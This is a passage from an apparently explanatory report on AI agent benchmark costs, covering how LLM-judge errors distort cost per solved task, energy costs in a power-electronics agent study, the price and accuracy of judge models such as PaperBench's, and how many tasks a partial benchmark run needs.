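- the number of attempts per task, how many runs crashed, and whether the average includes them.

The provider and date also help identify the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that one company had replaced its DeepSeek R1 model with a newer version without changing the name customers use to call it. A reader who looked up the price by name could get the price of a different model from the one tested.

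### Cost per solved task depends on the judge

Dividing the cost per attempt by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task. An agent that costs $0.50 per attempt and truly solves 40% of its tasks costs $1.25 per solved task. But a benchmark with an LLM judge uses the judged pass rate, so any error in that rate also affects the cost per solved task.

The table compares this agent with a better one that costs $1.00 per attempt and completes 80% of its tasks. It uses the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on 140 runs.

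| Grader | $0.50 per attempt, true 40% | $1.00 per attempt, true 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | $0.87 | $1.43 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | $1.76 | $2.14 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | $1.25 | $1.72 |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge halves the cheaper agent's pass rate. The agent and its total cost are unchanged, so the apparent cost per solved task rises from $0.87 to $1.76.

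The two agents actually cost the same per solved task, but all three judges make the better agent look more expensive because they narrow the gap in pass rates without changing the gap in price. A buyer who relied on these figures would choose the weaker agent without saving any money per solved task.

A lenient judge can make even a useless agent look cheap. Suppose an agent spends one cent per attempt and never completes a task. If the judge passes 45% of its runs, the benchmark will report a cost of about two cents per solved task. The true cost per solved task is infinite, because the agent never solves one.

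Correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors still leaves a wide range of possible costs per solved task. For a WebJudge score of 40%, the interval calculated earlier for the corrected pass rate was 19% to 61%. At $0.50 per attempt, that gives $0.82 to $2.63 per solved task.

### What solved tasks cost in the power-electronics study

Li and colleagues measured the cost per solved task without using an LLM judge. Their agents repaired, adjusted and built simulations of electrical equipment. A script then simulated each result again, where possible under conditions the agent had not seen, and ignored the agent's own report. The main results cover 2,041 runs, most of them by models on a small computer in the laboratory. The study measures cost in energy, time and tokens rather than dollars, but the arithmetic is the same:

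cost per solved task = cost of a successful run + [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × cost of a failed run

Here *p* is the pass rate, and (1 − *p*)/*p* is the average number of failures per success, which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 19 at 5%.

The main local model, Qwen's Flash-Next, built a simulation correctly in only 1 of 48 runs when the team limited it to 115,000 output tokens. A failed run used about 167 kilojoules (kJ), but the total per solved task was 8,357 kJ and about 70 hours. In 26 of the 48 runs, the agent used up its tokens before changing the empty template. When the team doubled the limit, the model succeeded in 32 of 62 runs, and the time per solved task fell to 5.2 hours.

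The 8,357 kJ figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single success. One more would have roughly halved it. Benchmarks should therefore always publish the number of successes beside the cost per solved task.

The model that used the least energy per run did not use the least per solved task. On repair tasks, the published figures imply that gpt-oss-120b used about 15 kJ per run and Flash-Next about 70 kJ. But gpt-oss-120b solved 8 of 111 tasks and Flash-Next solved 141 of 193, so gpt-oss-120b used 215 kJ per solved task and Flash-Next used 96 kJ. The two models may have had different mixes of tasks, though the difference in pass rates is very large.

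The same data show why the calculation needs the mean energy per run, not the median. The median gpt-oss-120b run used 8.6 kJ. Dividing this by the pass rate gives 119 kJ per solved task, little more than half the true figure, because the median leaves out most of the energy used by the longest runs.

Li and colleagues ask that any such figure be reported with the pass rate, the cost of a failure, the token limit, the size of the tasks and the rule for broken runs. A token total also needs the share that came from the cache. Task size made a large difference in their results. Flash-Next repaired small simulations 83% of the time, at 46 kJ per solved task, and the largest ones 57% of the time, at 192 kJ.

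They also point out that the formula does not cover the cost of accepting wrong results. If an agent's faulty design passes the check, the formula counts it as a success and leaves out any later cost of the fault. The largest cost in their study was labour, mainly for writing and testing the checks, and they did not measure it.

### What a judge costs

The cost of judging depends largely on how many times the judge calls a model. WebJudge makes one call for each screenshot plus two more, so a run with 100 screenshots needs 102 calls. Im's judge on tau2-bench made two calls per run, regardless of length, and shortened long transcripts to 12,000 characters.

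Im spent about $88, or 4 cents per run, on generating and judging 2,160 runs, but does not say how much of this went on judging. Grading all the runs again with the policy document cost another $5.10. The original judge used the same model and number of calls but a shorter prompt, so it probably cost less than $5.10, or under 6% of the $88. But it passed nearly all the failed runs, so its verdicts were poor value even at that price.

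PaperBench's judge is much more expensive because it grades every criterion separately. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. For each criterion, the judge ranks the agent's files by relevance, then reads the top ten along with the paper. Grading one attempt takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

To choose a judge model, Starace and colleagues compared five models' grades with experts' grades on partial replications of five papers. Both the experts and the models graded by deciding whether each criterion was met.

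| Judge model | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per attempt graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.59 | $8 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1-mini | 81% | 0.78 | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | $830 |

The cheapest judge was only slightly better than random guessing, which had an F1 of 0.49. The team chose o3-mini because o1 cost more than 12 times as much for one more point of accuracy. Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. Even at 12 hours and $100 an hour, an expert would cost $1,200, or 18 times as much as o3-mini.

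This is a good case for using a model, but despite its 83% accuracy, the o3-mini judge was least reliable on the criteria that determined most of the agents' scores. It was best at checking whether results matched those in the paper, with an F1 of 0.94, and worst at checking whether code was correct, with 0.72. Agents earned nearly all their points for code. The best agent in the main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 35.4% on the code criteria and 0.7% on matching results.

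PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark, grades only the code criteria, which cuts the cost of judging from $66 to about $10 per attempt. In another experiment, merging detailed criteria into broader ones made grading about ten times cheaper and produced a score close to the original. The published comparison covers only one attempt, and Starace and colleagues also saw cases where merging criteria worked badly.

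Dev and colleagues plotted each judge's total cost against its average accuracy across four sets of tests, and found that a cheap judge can be as accurate as an expensive one. On the edited agent transcripts, Llama 4 Maverick matched GPT-4o's accuracy at roughly a tenth of the cost. But GPT-4o cost only about 12 cents for all 32 transcripts, so price would hardly be a reason to choose between them for a test of that size.

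They also divided each judge's cost by its accuracy to get a price per percentage point. Across all four sets, this price ranged from $0.001 for Llama to $0.022 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is a poor way to choose a judge, because flipping a coin costs nothing and gets about half of all pass-or-fail verdicts right, so it would beat every model. The price of each additional correct verdict is more useful, as in the comparison between o3-mini and o1.

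### Whose bill is it?

Published agent costs differ in whether they include grading. Starace and colleagues report $400 for the agent's attempt and $66 for grading it, while Im reports one total for both. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard calculates costs from the model calls it logs while an agent works and grades the results later, which suggests that its figures exclude the judge's cost.

Adding the judge's cost to the agent's makes agents look closer in price than they are. Suppose one agent costs $20 per attempt and another costs $80. If judging adds $66 per attempt, the totals are $86 and $146, so an agent that is four times as expensive appears to cost only 1.7 times as much. Someone who uses the agent at work pays only for the agent, while someone who repeats the benchmark also pays for the judge, so both need to see the two amounts separately.

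Judging costs can also differ between agents for reasons that have little to do with their quality. With WebJudge, an agent that takes more steps produces more screenshots and costs more to judge. Later switching a benchmark to a cheaper judge would also lower every agent's combined cost. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, the documentation for a version of PaperBench in a public collection of evaluations, describes separate settings for the agent's model and the judge's model and recommends using the same judge when comparing agents.

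Some judge calls belong in the agent's cost. If an agent uses a judge to decide whether to retry a task or which answer to submit, a user would have to pay for those calls too.

### Running fewer tasks

Teams can reduce both costs by running only part of a benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, July 2026) tested how often a partial run leads to the same conclusion as a full run about which of two agents is better. The study took published results for every task and revealed them in random order to simulate an evaluation in progress. At each point, it used a statistical rule to conclude that one agent was ahead by the required margin, conclude that it was not, or leave the comparison open.

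Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if the rule contradicted the full benchmark in at most 5% of cases in either direction, reached a conclusion before covering every group of tasks (such as each software project) in at most 5% of cases, and left at most 25% of comparisons open. The table shows the smallest sufficient share for three margins.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | Lead of more than 5 points | Lead of more than 10 points |
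|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% | 55% | 35% |

On AppWorld, where agents operate apps through code, 88 tasks would have been enough, but on SWE-bench Verified a team would have had to run nearly all the tasks. After a quarter of those tasks, the rule made few mistakes, but only because it left 94% of the comparisons undecided.

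The requirement to cover every software project in proportion to its size is probably a major reason for the 90% figure. Close scores cannot be the main reason so many comparisons stayed undecided, because more than two thirds of the pairs on SWE-bench Verified finished over 10 points apart. On SWE-bench Lite, when one task fewer was required from each project, 75% of the tasks were enough to detect any lead. A team with a looser rule could therefore stop earlier, but might miss a project where the weaker agent does better.

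Running the cheapest tasks first was a bad way to save money. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the total cost, but it never covered the airline, retail and telecom tasks in the required proportions. The partial run missed the lead in four of the five comparisons where one agent led by more than 5 points on the full benchmark, perhaps because cheap tasks are unlike the rest. These counts are small because the τ-bench data include only four agents.

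These benchmarks rely mainly on programmed checks. An LLM judge's errors usually increase the number of tasks a comparison needs, so a team that switches to an LLM judge cannot assume that 15% or 25% of the tasks will still be enough.
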